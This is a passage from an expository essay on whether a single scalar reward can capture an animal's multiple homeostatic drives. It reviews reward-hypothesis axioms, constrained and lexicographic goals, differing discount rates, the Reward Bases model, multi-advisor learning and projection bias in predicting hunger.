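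In a further experiment, Yoshida and colleagues kept the first metabolism and gave one nutrient more weight inside D, in ratios from 1:1 to 16:1. As the ratio grew, the animals moved gradually from the first rule toward the third. Weights are therefore compatible with drive reduction, because they can set how much each shortfall counts toward the total while the reward remains the fall in that total.

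In a 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues extend the theory to cases in which one need affects another. During an infection, a fever moves body temperature away from its set point but helps clear the infection, so an agent that looks far enough ahead will accept the fever. They also say that recent models of salt and water appetite capture the competition between needs, and they cite work by Hall and colleagues that traces some of the loss of pleasure in depression to a distorted drive function.

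Some evidence in the review complicates the earlier account of taste, because it shows that effects after swallowing can shape preferences too. Grove and colleagues separated the effects of drinking from those of absorbing water, and found that mice can learn to prefer a fluid because it rehydrates them. This is compatible with Keramati and Gutkin's reply if the animal learns from experience what each taste will do to its body.

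Keramati and Gutkin limited their theory to rewards tied to a regulated quantity and left companionship and novelty as open problems. The review goes further, citing a proposal that people set financial goals that work as set points, and evidence for a brain circuit that regulates social contact much like a bodily need. The social case has some biological support, but for money it is harder to see how we could identify the set point independently of the behavior it is meant to explain.

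## Are there multi-drive goals that no scalar reward can express?

Under both need-weighted reward and drive reduction, the animal maximizes an expected discounted sum of numbers. An animal could have other kinds of goals. It might want as much food as it can get while keeping its average water intake above some level, or it might refuse to give up any water at all for food. Some of these goals can't be expressed by any scalar reward, but others can once we add the right variable to the state.

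### Five conditions on an animal's preferences

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a reward can express. They describe a goal as preferences over histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries that pick a history at random. The preferences don't depend on the environment, so an animal in a desert can prefer ten drinks to ten meals even if the desert offers neither.

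A reward can express such preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. "Express" here means that there is a reward r and a discount factor γ for which the utility u of a history that starts with step t and continues with history h is

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

and the animal always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A reward that depends only on the current step, like r, is a Markov reward. The discount factor can vary from step to step between 0 and 1, so the theorem allows more than the single γ of the fork world.

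Completeness requires the animal, given any two lotteries, to prefer one or be indifferent between them. It can't find a meal and a drink impossible to compare. Abel and colleagues think this may be too much to ask of people, who might find happiness and justice incomparable. It is less of a worry for hunger and thirst, because an animal at a fork between food and water has to go one way or the other. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring food to water, water to salt and salt to food.

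Independence requires that if the animal prefers food to water, it also prefers a coin flip that gives food on heads and salt on tails to one that gives water on heads and salt on tails. This must hold however the coins are weighted, as long as both are weighted the same way. Continuity requires that if the animal also prefers water to salt, then at some odds a gamble between food and salt is exactly as good to it as water for certain.

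Temporal γ-indifference concerns delay. If we put the same step t in front of two histories, A and B, the strength of the animal's preference between them must change by the factor γ(t), which can depend on t but not on A or B. Bowling and colleagues express this without using utilities. The animal must be indifferent between these two lotteries:

- (t, A) with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
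- (t, B) with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

When γ(t) = 1, both lotteries are fair coin tosses, and by the axiom the animal doesn't mind which history gets the extra step.

Ordinary hunger seems to break this last axiom. An animal may prefer food to water now but water to food after a meal. Adding a meal before both options then reverses its preference, which would require a negative γ(t). The problem disappears if the animal's observations include its hunger, as in the basic construction, because eating when hungry and eating when full are then different steps with different rewards.

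This remedy applies generally. The other four axioms are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory, and they already guarantee a utility for every history. Bowling and colleagues point out that we could then define the reward for a step as how much it changes the utility of the history so far. That reward depends on the whole past, so it is Markov only if the state records the whole past. So if a goal violates only temporal γ-indifference, the state is missing some of the history that the reward depends on.

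### A floor under expected water

Suppose the animal wants as much food as possible, provided its expected water intake is at least 1 unit. This kind of constrained problem is a standard challenge to the reward hypothesis.

Bowling and colleagues study it in an environment where the agent chooses left or right twice, which gives four histories: LL, LR, RL and RR. At our fork, each left turn brings a unit of food and each right turn a unit of water. The table ignores discounting.

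| Option | Expected food | Expected water | Meets the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| LL | 2 | 0 | No |
| Coin toss between RL and RR | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Coin toss between LL and RR | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The animal prefers RL to LL, because LL leaves it without water. Independence requires that it still prefer RL after we mix each option with an equal chance of RR. But both mixtures meet the floor, and the one with LL has more food, so the preference reverses.

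Continuity fails too. The animal prefers RL to RR, which brings no food, and RR to LL, so continuity requires some gamble between RL and LL to be exactly as good as RR. No such gamble exists, because any chance of LL pushes expected water below 1, which makes the gamble worse than RR, and with no chance of LL the gamble is RL, which is better than RR.

Suppose we reward the animal with food + k × water. If k is less than 1, the best history is LL, and if k is more than 1, it is RR. At k = 1, all four histories score 2, so the animal can respect the floor by choosing RL, but it would get the same reward for LL.

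*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a cleverer reward formula on the same states would not help. The proof covers goals that rank policies by their expected totals on several rewards. If any single reward ranks all policies in the same order as such a goal, then so does a fixed weighted sum of the original rewards. The result resembles economist John Harsanyi's theorem about combining the preferences of a group. Skalse and Abate conclude that no single reward can express the goal of maximizing one reward subject to a constraint on another, unless the constraint makes no difference or the two rewards rank policies identically.

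This is a real exception to the reward hypothesis, but I doubt that it describes an animal. A farmer with a hundred animals might reasonably care about their average intake of water, but a single animal needs the water it actually drinks. The coin toss between LL and RR meets the floor on average intake even though the animal gets no water half the time. When the coin lands on LL, going without water is acceptable only because the animal would have drunk if the coin had landed the other way. Bowling and colleagues make a similar point with their principle of sequential consistency, under which the best way to continue after a history shouldn't depend on alternative pasts that never happened. Constrained problems violate this principle.

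If the floor applies to the water the animal actually drinks, a scalar reward can express the goal. Suppose the animal's score is its food minus 3 for every unit of water below 1. Then RL and LR score 1, RR scores 0, LL scores 2 − 3 = −1, and the coin toss between LL and RR averages −0.5. The animal only has to remember, on the second trial, whether it drank on the first.

### Water before everything else

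Vamplew and colleagues give another exception, lexicographic ordering, in which one objective has strict priority over another. An animal that puts water first in this way always chooses the option with more water, however small the difference, and considers food only to break ties.

No real-valued utility can represent this ordering when water can take any value between 0 and 1. If one could, then for each amount of water, the utility with a unit of food would be higher than the utility without it, and there would be a fraction between these two numbers. The gaps for different amounts of water couldn't overlap, because an outcome with more water always ranks higher, so each amount would need its own fraction. But there are uncountably many amounts between 0 and 1 and only countably many fractions.

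Strict priority also violates continuity. Suppose the animal prefers a drink to a meal and a meal to nothing. A gamble between a drink and nothing beats the meal if there is any chance of the drink, and loses to it if there is none, so no probability of the drink makes the gamble exactly as good as the meal. Expected water varies continuously even at our fork, because a policy can turn right with any probability. Skalse and Abate accordingly find that no reward reproduces strict priority unless the objectives rank policies in the same order, in exactly opposite orders, or not at all.

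In a finite problem, maximizing a scalar reward with a large weight on water can still find the policy that is best when water has strict priority over food. Suppose any two deterministic policies with different expected discounted water differ by at least 0.1 units, and no two policies differ in food by more than 5. If we give water a weight of 51 and food a weight of 1, any difference in water between deterministic policies is worth at least 5.1, which is more than any difference in food. Some deterministic policy is always best under strict priority, so maximizing this reward finds it.

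The same reward ranks some of the other policies in the wrong order. For example, a randomized policy might yield 0.01 units less water than the best policy but 5 units more food. The lost water lowers the total by only 0.51, so this policy scores higher than the best one, though a strictly lexicographic animal would reject it. The weight needed on water also depends on the environment. With γ = 0.9, a drink 50 steps away adds only about 0.005 to discounted water, so the weight would have to be nearly 1,000 for that drink to outweigh 5 units of food.

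Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly because a learner in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. That is a fair point, and it applies to animals too. But the policies that this reward ranks wrongly give up a little water for a lot of food, and I can't think of an animal that would refuse that trade.

A more realistic kind of priority depends on need. An animal might ignore food until its thirst falls to 0.5. A scalar reward can express this, because we can set the drive weight of food to zero whenever thirst is above 0.5.

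### Trade-offs that no fixed weights select

The fork now gets a middle path, which leads to a poor slice of melon that delivers (0.4, 0.4). The melon is Pareto optimal among the three paths, meaning that no other path offers more of one outcome without less of the other. Yet no fixed weights make it the best choice. With a weight of 1 for both food and water, the melon scores 0.8 and each arm scores 1. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the melon scores at most 0.8 times the larger weight and one of the arms scores the larger weight.

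If we plot food against water, the melon lies below the straight line joining the two arms, so the frontier of best trade-offs curves inward. Vamplew and colleagues cite these concave regions as a limit on scalar reward, but the example shows a limit only on linear weighting. A reward can be any function of state and action, so we could give 0.4 for the melon and 0 for either arm.

That reward would suit an animal that benefits only from food and water together, so that its score is the smaller of its two totals. Its best choice depends on whether the average is taken before or after finding the smaller total. A coin toss between the arms gives 0.5 units of each on average, which beats the melon. But on any actual trial the animal gets one unit of one and none of the other, so the smaller total is always 0. The animal should toss the coin if it cares about the smaller of the two expected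 totals, and take the melon if it cares about the expected value of the smaller total.

Over two trials, the second of these goals requires memory. If the state is just "at the fork", the best policy is to take the melon twice, for a score of 0.8. An animal that knows its running totals can go left and then right, getting one unit of each and a score of 1. Once the state includes the totals, the reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises the smaller total. Skalse and Abate also observe that, for goals of this type, what to do next may depend on how much of each reward the agent already has.

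Memory also resolves an example from *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023), which describes a task by listing acceptable and unacceptable policies. Suppose an animal alternates between two patches that both have food and water, and it should eat at one patch and drink at the other, in either arrangement. No scalar reward on the two patches makes only these two routines optimal. If drinking at the first patch and eating at the second is optimal, then drinking must be at least as good as eating at the first patch, and eating must be at least as good as drinking at the second. If the opposite routine is also optimal, the reverse must hold as well. Eating and drinking must then be equally good at each patch, so all four routines tie.

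Miura uses several rewards and sets a minimum for each. With γ = 0.9, drinking at only one patch gives a discounted total of about 5.3 or 4.7 drinks, depending on the patch. Drinking at both gives 10, and drinking at neither gives 0. Two minimums that together require a total between 2 and 8 therefore allow exactly the two acceptable routines. Miura proves that some set of rewards and minimums can allow exactly the acceptable policies if and only if no unacceptable policy has the same discounted visits to states and actions as a mixture of acceptable ones.

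One reward is also enough if the animal remembers what it did at the last patch. We give it a reward of 1 whenever it does something different. This agrees with Bowling and colleagues, who trace the failure in this example to temporal γ-indifference. A body with set points provides much of this memory, since an animal that has just eaten is less hungry and finds water relatively more rewarding.

### Carrying a running total

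Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, turn the running total into a general method. They add to the state a quantity they call the stock, which can be a list with one entry for each kind of outcome. If c is the present stock and r the outcome that the agent receives next, the new stock is

c′ = (c + r) / γ

Without discounting, the stock is its starting value plus everything received so far. With discounting, dividing by γ keeps past and future outcomes on the same scale. The stock plus the discounted future outcomes is then always proportional to the starting stock plus the discounted total for the whole life.

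The agent can then pursue goals that depend on the total in a nonlinear way, such as staying close to a target. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that maximizing the expected value of a function f of the total is equivalent to maximizing an ordinary discounted reward, provided that f meets some technical conditions. The main one is that shrinking the stock by γ must change f in a regular way:

f(γc) = α f(c) + (1 − α) f(0)

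Here α is the discount factor for the new reward, which is α f(c′) − f(c) + (1 − α) f(0).

Ávila Pires and colleagues apply this to homeostasis. The stock starts as the body's deviation from its set point in each quantity, for example −3 for food and −4 for water, and f is minus the overall distance from the set point. Without discounting, their general theorem gives a reward equal to the old distance minus the new one, which is Keramati and Gutkin's drive-reduction reward. They also suggest a version that penalizes only shortfalls, since a well-fed animal has no reason to return to the edge of hunger. If the expected shortfall is constrained to be zero, the animal must meet its floor with probability one.

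The match with Keramati and Gutkin is less close than it looks, because their agent has a reason to keep its need low along the way only if it discounts future rewards. With γ = 0.9 and plain distance, the reward is D(c) − 0.9 D(c′). In the earlier analysis of shaping, a reward of this form gave an animal no reason to eat. It does give one here, because each division by γ enlarges the stock, which exactly offsets the discounting. A shortfall of 9 units grows to 10 if the animal goes one step without food. But a surplus grows in the same way, and an animal exactly at its set point stays there without eating. This is unrealistic as a model of metabolism unless the modeler also enters what the body uses up as a negative outcome.

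### When food and water have different discount rates

In the fork world, food and water had the same discount factor. Suppose instead that the discount factor is 0.5 for food and 0.9 for water, the drive weights are equal, and the animal must choose between 3 units of food and 1 unit of water.

| Steps until it eats or drinks | Value of 3 food | Value of 1 water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
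| 2 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

From two steps away, the animal plans to drink, but it eats when it arrives. This violates temporal γ-indifference, under which an extra step of delay can only weaken a preference, but here the second step reverses it.

In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) proves a general version of this result. The combined preferences must obey the axioms of expected utility and be dynamically consistent, meaning that the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions match the preferences it will have tomorrow. The agent must also be indifferent between two options whenever they are equally good under every separate objective. These conditions can't all hold for arbitrary objectives with different discount factors.

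The core of the proof uses Harsanyi's theorem, which implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values. If two futures starting one step from now differ only in food, food's discount factor multiplies the difference between them by 0.5, so the combined discount factor must be 0.5. The same argument for two futures that differ only in water shows that it must be 0.9, which is a contradiction.

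Pitis illustrates the damage with an agent that can work or play at each step. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Always working has a value of 3.00, and playing once before working forever has a value of 3.20, the highest of any plan. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up always playing, which is worth only 1.00.

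Adding more state fixes this too. For each objective, Pitis adds a number that multiplies the objective's weight and updates at every step. If we set the combined discount factor to 0.9, water keeps its full weight while food's weight is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 at each step. After two steps, the food is worth 3 × (0.5/0.9)² ≈ 0.93 and the water is worth 1, so the animal drinks as planned.

I find this convincing as mathematics but much less convincing as a theory of hunger. Ten steps after the animal starts planning, food's weight has fallen to about 0.003 of its original value, however hungry the animal is. Pitis recognizes this problem, which arises because dynamic consistency makes the initial preferences determine all later ones. He suggests resetting the factors from time to time or letting old preferences fade, though either would sacrifice some consistency.

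One drive can be more urgent than another without having a different discount factor. Vamplew and colleagues claim that pain and hunger could not share a reward signal because they matter on different time scales. But suppose an animal loses 1 unit of reward for every step a thorn stays in and 0.01 for every step it is mildly hungry. Removing the thorn first prolongs the hunger by one step and reduces reward by an extra 0.01, whereas eating first reduces it by an extra 1. An animal with one reward and one discount factor will therefore remove the thorn before eating. Vamplew and colleagues would be right about a reward on the original state if the two drives discounted the future differently, but the greater urgency of pain doesn't show that they do.

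### What more state can and cannot repair

Adding history to the state allows different rewards for events that previously had to receive the same one, such as a first meal and a second, or a drink after a meal and a drink after another drink. This is enough for a scalar reward to handle satiety, Miura's two patches, floors on actual intake, scores that depend on the smaller total, and inconsistent discounting.

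However much internal state we add, the agent still maximizes expected reward. The expected reward of a coin toss between two histories is always halfway between their separate totals, so the agent's preferences will satisfy independence and continuity. More state therefore can't reproduce a minimum on expected water, or the strict priority of one drive over another when amounts vary continuously. It also can't make incomparable options comparable or remove a cycle of preferences.

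An agent may need to remember past rewards to meet a goal that involves risk. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 more. Suppose the reward is food and an animal's score is its average total minus 4 times the variance. If it always takes the extra food, it is equally likely to end with 1 or 2 units and scores 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. If it takes the extra food only after getting none, which requires remembering the first outcome, it always ends with 1 unit and scores 1.

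Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to temporal γ-indifference and say that adding state overcomes it. They are right about the best policy. If the state includes total food, a final reward of food − 4 × (food − 1)² leads the animal to end with exactly 1 unit. But the goal also violates the independence axiom. The animal prefers 1 unit for certain to nothing, yet it prefers nothing, which scores 0, to an even chance of 1 unit, which has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 and so scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5. No reward can reproduce that ordering, because the expected reward of the even chance is always halfway between the rewards for 1 unit and for nothing.

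A reward that makes the right policy optimal is much easier to find than one that ranks every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate note that for any stationary deterministic policy, there is a reward that makes it optimal. For example, we could give the agent a reward of 1 whenever it follows the policy and 0 otherwise. But we would have to know the policy beforehand, and such a reward would not explain why an animal behaves that way.

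There are ways besides memory to extend what an objective can express. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. Among them, reward machines, which keep a finite record of what has happened and change the reward accordingly, can express some tasks that long-run average reward and a logic of "always" and "eventually" can't, but each of those can express tasks that reward machines can't. The researchers found no method that was both the most expressive and easy to optimize.

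None of these exceptions applies to an animal whose drive weights depend on its internal state and which maximizes the expected discounted sum of weighted outcomes, because its preferences satisfy all five axioms. Switching between food and water, however often, doesn't by itself break any of them. To show that an animal's drives don't fit into one reward, an experimenter would need evidence about its choices between gambles, with hunger, thirst and past intake all controlled. People do break independence in such choices, as in the Allais paradox that Abel and colleagues cite, although Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's behavior can depart from a goal that is itself consistent.

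## If the rewards agree, do the learned values agree too?

Two agents can receive the same reward at every step and still learn different values for the same place, because a value estimates all the rewards that will follow. By the time a distant outcome arrives, the animal may be less hungry or may have gone somewhere else. We need the full equations of the Reward Bases model to see when the component-value agent and the combined-state agent agree.

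### One value for each outcome

Millidge and colleagues start from the weighted sum. Write oᵢ(x) for the amount of outcome i in external state x, wᵢ for its drive weight, and Σ for adding up over all the outcomes. The reward is

r(x) = Σ wᵢ oᵢ(x)

The animal then learns a component value Vᵢ for each outcome by ordinary TD learning, with the amount of that outcome in place of the reward:

δᵢ = oᵢ(x) + γ Vᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x)

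After each step, Vᵢ(x) changes by α δᵢ. The animal gets its total value by applying its present drive weights to the component values:

V(x) = Σ wᵢ Vᵢ(x)

Millidge and colleagues call the oᵢ "reward bases" and the Vᵢ "value bases", and they regard the last equation as the new part of their model.

If the weights never change, this total equals the ordinary scalar value. To prove it, we put the weighted sum into the definition of value:

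V(x) = E[ Σ wᵢ oᵢ(x) + γ Σ wᵢ oᵢ(x′) + γ² Σ wᵢ oᵢ(x″) + … ]

The weights are constants, so we can move them outside the average:

V(x) = Σ wᵢ E[ oᵢ(x) + γ oᵢ(x′) + γ² oᵢ(x″) + … ] = Σ wᵢ Vᵢ(x)

The proof requires fixed weights and one discount factor for all outcomes. It also requires a single policy, so that every average E is taken over the same possible futures.

Under these conditions the two designs also agree while they are still learning. If the scalar value equals the weighted sum of the component values before a step, the scalar prediction error equals the weighted sum of the component errors. With the same learning rate, the scalar value therefore still equals the weighted sum after the update. After the first trip down the left arm of the fork, for example, the food arm was worth 0.3 to both agents.

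Millidge and colleagues illustrate the equality in a 6 × 6 grid with three objects, each a different kind of outcome. Their agents moved at random for 1,000 steps. With all three weights at 1, the component values added up to the values an ordinary TD learner had found from the summed reward. Changing the weights to 1, 0.5 and 0 gave new totals from the same component values, without any more learning.

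The earlier choice between food and water broke the condition of a single discount factor, because food was discounted at 0.5 and water at 0.9. Millidge and colleagues accept that separate discount factors would break the equivalence. They think such factors are plausible, since people discount money much more slowly than food or water.

Their model also has a version in which need affects learning itself. It multiplies each component's prediction error by the drive weight, and the component value then changes by α wᵢ² δᵢ. An animal with a weight of 0.5 for water learns about water at a quarter of the speed it would at a weight of 1, and at a weight of 0 it learns nothing about water. With fixed weights above zero, the component values still end up the same, but the two designs no longer agree during learning. Millidge and colleagues adopted this version partly because of an experiment in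 which fish chose a stimulus more often if they had first met it when hungry than when full.

### Values belong to a policy

Millidge and colleagues write that when the animal's needs change, the model allows "instant generalisation of the optimal value function", but their proof doesn't support the word "optimal". A component value is the amount of food or water the animal can expect if it keeps behaving as it did while learning. In the grid, for example, the animal learned its values while wandering at random. New weights give the value of the old behavior under the new needs, and the animal can often do better by behaving differently.

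Suppose an experimenter puts an animal in one of two rooms each day. The left room has 1 unit of food and 1 unit of water, and the animal may take only one. The right room has 0.6 units of food and no water. On half the days the animal is only hungry, with a weight of 1 for food and 0 for water. On the other days it is only thirsty, and the weights are reversed. In the left room it eats on hungry days and drinks on thirsty ones.

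The component-value agent doesn't include its bodily condition in the state, so it averages over both kinds of day. It learns to expect 0.5 units of food and 0.5 units of water in the left room, and 0.6 units of food in the right room. When the experimenter lets it choose a room on a hungry day, the left room scores 0.5 and the right room 0.6, so it goes right. If it had gone left, it would have taken the food dish and eaten a whole unit. The combined-state agent has a separate entry for "left room, hungry", with a value of 1, so it goes left.

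The problem arises because the policy depends on need, and the component values don't record which need led to which choice. Changing needs don't cause it, since the weights stay the same throughout the hungry day.

Old values are still useful. Suppose an animal has learned the exact values of moving at random, and its weights now stay fixed. A standard result guarantees that choosing the action with the highest learned value at each step will do at least as well as continuing to move at random, but not that it will do as well as possible.

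This may help explain a result from Millidge and colleagues, who made one of three objects valuable at a time and then changed which one. Their agent adapted quickly after each change but still needed some retraining. They attribute the need for retraining to imprecise values. Another possible cause is that the agent had learned how soon it would come across the new target while heading for the old one.

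### When the need changes before the outcome arrives

A hungry animal chooses between two paths. Both begin with a food pellet. The first path then has another pellet, and the second has a unit of water. The hunger weight starts at 1 and falls to 0 after one pellet. The thirst weight stays at 0.5, and γ is 0.9.

| Path | Component-value agent | Combined-state agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pellet, then pellet | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 |
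| Pellet, then water | 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45 |

The component-value agent chooses two pellets, and the combined-state agent chooses a pellet and water. Both agents know exactly what each path contains and receive the same reward for every item. The component-value agent expects 1.9 but gets 1, because it multiplies the second pellet's value by its current hunger, which the first pellet will remove.

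The mistake matters only because the paths don't meet again. If the animal could choose again after the first pellet, it would use its new weights to value another pellet at 0 and the water at 0.5, and it would go to the water. A component-value agent that can keep changing course will often behave much like one that foresees its needs.

Present weights can also make an animal undervalue what it will need. Suppose an animal has a hunger weight of 0.2 and a thirst weight of 0, but its thirst weight will be 1 in two steps. One path leads to a unit of food in two steps and the other to a unit of water. Both agents score the food at 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.162, but the component-value agent scores the water at 0, while the combined-state agent scores it at 0.81.

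The size of the error depends on how much needs change within the period the discount factor covers. Suppose an animal with a hunger of 0.8 eats one pellet at every step. Valuing every future pellet at its present hunger gives a total of 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. If each pellet lowers hunger by 0.001, the correct value is 7.91, so the error is small. If each pellet lowers hunger by 0.1, the correct value is −1, because the animal soon passes its set point and keeps eating.

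The component-value agent could predict food and water separately and still match the combined-state agent's values if we gave it a state that includes hunger and thirst, and had it predict each outcome already multiplied by the weight that will apply when the outcome arrives. It would then predict 1 from food and 0 from water on the first path, and 1 from food and 0.45 from water on the second, which add up to the combined-state agent's values. But its predictions would now depend on need, and it could no longer apply new weights to old predictions.

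### An agent that never leaves the fork

In the two-room example, both components learned from the same behavior. A different problem arises if each instead learns as though it alone controlled the animal.

In the fork example, food and water both have a weight of 1, and walking down an arm and eating or drinking at the end counts as one action. The animal can also wait at the fork for a step, and the trial ends when it eats or drinks. Suppose each component uses Q-learning, a common method that values an action by assuming the best possible action will follow it. The food component's best action is to turn left, and the water component's is to turn right.

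| Action | Food component | Water component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Turn right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Waiting has the highest score, so the animal waits. One step later the scores are the same, and it waits again. The score of 1.8 counts both a meal and a drink on the next step, although the animal can have only one.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call a state like this an attractor. If the two rewards are r₁ and r₂, waiting scores γ(r₁ + r₂) and leaving scores whichever reward is larger. With γ = 0.9, the animal stays put unless one need is more than nine times the other. An animal with a hunger of 0.8 and a thirst of 0.3 would score waiting at 0.99 and eating at 0.8, so it would starve even though it could reach food. Growing hungrier and thirstier wouldn't save it, because if both needs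 rise by the same amount, their ratio moves closer to 1.

Laroche and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, the donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose. But the agent at the fork gets stuck because it does two operations in the wrong order, not because of a tie. Acting at random now and then doesn't correct the values. An agent should add up the components for each action and then take the largest total. Separate Q-learners each take their own largest value first, and the agent adds up the results. That sum is never smaller than the correct value, and it is too large whenever the components disagree about the best action.

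The trap disappears if the experimenter returns the animal to the fork after every meal or drink. The food and water components then each value the fork at 10, because one expects a unit of food on every step and the other a unit of water. Turning left scores 10 for food and 9 for water, a total of 19, while waiting scores 9 + 9 = 18. Both totals are still far too high, because the animal can't eat and drink on the same step, but it now moves instead of waiting. This fits a theorem of Laroche and colleagues, which rules out attractors if no action is worse for any component than losing a turn.

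Movement through space usually breaks that condition, because a step toward one thing is often a step away from another. Laroche and colleagues give an example with three fruits, each two moves away in a different direction, and a wall on the fourth side. A move toward one fruit takes the agent farther from the other two. With γ = 0.9, such a move scores 0.9 + 2 × 0.729 = 2.358, and walking into the wall scores 3 × 0.81 = 2.43. The agent therefore walks into the wall indefinitely, as it would for any γ between 0.5 and 1.

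The same thing happened in Pac-Boy, a maze game in which each fruit gives a reward of 1 and touching either of two ghosts gives −10. Laroche and colleagues gave each of the 75 possible fruit positions its own component. With γ = 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ = 0.4, it played almost perfectly. But a low discount factor makes distant fruit worth very little, so when the researchers added random noise to the rewards, the components could no longer detect fruit that was far away.

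### Learning from what the whole agent does

A better remedy is for every component to predict what the whole agent will do. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied a system of subagents, each with its own reward. An arbitrator adds up the subagents' values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. They found that the system reaches the best overall policy if the subagents learn by Sarsa, but falls short if they use Q-learning. Sarsa is a TD method that values an action by what the agent actually does next, even when another action would bring the subagent more reward.

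Suppose the agent is at the fork and would turn left on its next step. The food component scores waiting at 0.9, and the water component scores it at 0 because the agent won't drink. The total of 0.9 is less than the 1 for turning left now, so the agent leaves. If the agent's policy were to wait forever, both components would score waiting at 0, and the agent would still leave.

The basic Reward Bases model avoids this problem for the same reason, since its component values come from what the animal does, not from what would be best for hunger or thirst alone.

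Laroche and colleagues proposed a similar remedy, called empathic planning, and proved that it leads to the best policy if every component observes the full state. The sum of the component values for an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted sum for the agent's next action, which is by definition the action with the highest sum. An ordinary optimal learner's values satisfy the same equation, and that equation has only one solution, so the summed values must equal the optimal learner's values.

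The component-value agent doesn't meet the condition about the full state. If a component can't observe the animal's hunger and thirst, it can't predict which way the animal will turn. This is why the food prediction for the left room mixed hungry days with thirsty ones in the two-room example. The guarantee therefore requires each component to use the combined state, which the component-value agent was meant to avoid. In practice, partial information can be good enough. In Pac-Boy, empathic components that each observed only the agent's position and one fruit played almost perfectly with γ = 0.9, and they handled noise much better than the short-sighted Q-learners did.

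Components could also assume that the agent will act at random. With three equally likely actions at the fork, waiting scores about 0.86, so the agent leaves. But Laroche and colleagues found that such an agent is too cautious near danger. It would avoid crossing a bridge, because its components assume it will move at random and might fall off.

### A formula that runs from one design to the other

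Whether animals weight future outcomes by present need, future need, or something in between is an empirical question. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin give a formula that covers the whole range. They argue that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much.

Let u(c, s) be the utility of consuming c in state s, where the state might be a level of hunger. A person who is now in state s′ predicts the utility of consuming c in a future state s as

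ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − b) u(c, s) + b u(c, s′)

Here b is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the bias. If b is 0, the person values a future meal by the hunger she will have when she eats it, as the combined-state agent does. If b is 1, she values it by her present hunger, like the component-value agent.

With this formula, the pellet-then-pellet path scores 1 + 0.9b. The pellet-then-water path scores 1.45 whatever b is, because thirst doesn't change. The two paths score the same at b = 0.5, and an animal with a stronger bias chooses two pellets.

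The formula describes errors about the weights but not errors about the policy. Loewenstein and colleagues assume that the person correctly predicts how her state will change and misjudges only how much she will enjoy things. A component-value agent can also mispredict its own future choices, as in the two-room example.

Projection bias can make people change their plans without learning anything new. A hungry person plans a large dessert, then no longer wants dessert after her main course. The bias does the most harm when a decision is hard to undo. Suppose a tool lasts ten days and is worth 1 a day on average, so its true worth is 10. If a shopper values a day's use at 3 today and b is 0.5, the tool seems to her to be worth 10 + 0.5 × 10 × (3 − 1) = 20, and she may buy it while her enthusiasm is unusually high.

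Loewenstein and colleagues regard the formula as too simple for general use. It requires the same b for thirst as for a craving for cocaine, and it can't describe someone who predicts hunger well when full but predicts fullness badly when hungry. They also note that it would make little difference if people misjudged how hungry they would be rather than how hunger would change their tastes. These are different errors for a theory of learning, and choices alone may not distinguish them.

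We can roughly estimate b from some of the evidence they review. In an experiment on coffee mugs by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein, people who owned a mug asked $6.37 for it on average, and people who didn't own one offered $1.85. The researchers paid both groups to guess the other group's price accurately. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both guesses lie a little under halfway from the correct price to the guesser's own, which corresponds to a b of about 0.45. But these people were predicting strangers' tastes, not their own future tastes, and owning a mug is a very different state from being thirsty.

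### Choosing next week's snack

*Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) reports a field experiment on hunger. The researchers offered free snacks to 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam, including banks, shops and a hospital. Each person chose a snack to receive one week later, either a healthy one (apples or bananas) or an unhealthy one (chocolate bars, crisps or coated nuts).

Half the employees chose a snack for the following week just after lunch, when most would be full, and half chose late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. Within each half, the researchers promised 50 people delivery after lunch and the other 50 delivery late in the afternoon. The table gives the percentage of each group that chose an unhealthy snack.

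| When choosing | Hungry at delivery | Full at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

The figure for people who were hungry when they chose but expected to be full is uncertain, because the paper's text implies 42% and one of its tables implies 44% (22 of 50 people).

Both present and future hunger affected how much people valued the snack. If only future hunger had mattered, the two rows would be the same, and if only present hunger had mattered, the two columns would be the same. Future hunger had the larger effect, with an F statistic of 23.6 against 8.5 for present hunger, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Read and van Leeuwen also found no interaction. Hungry people misjudged being full about as much as full people misjudged being hungry.

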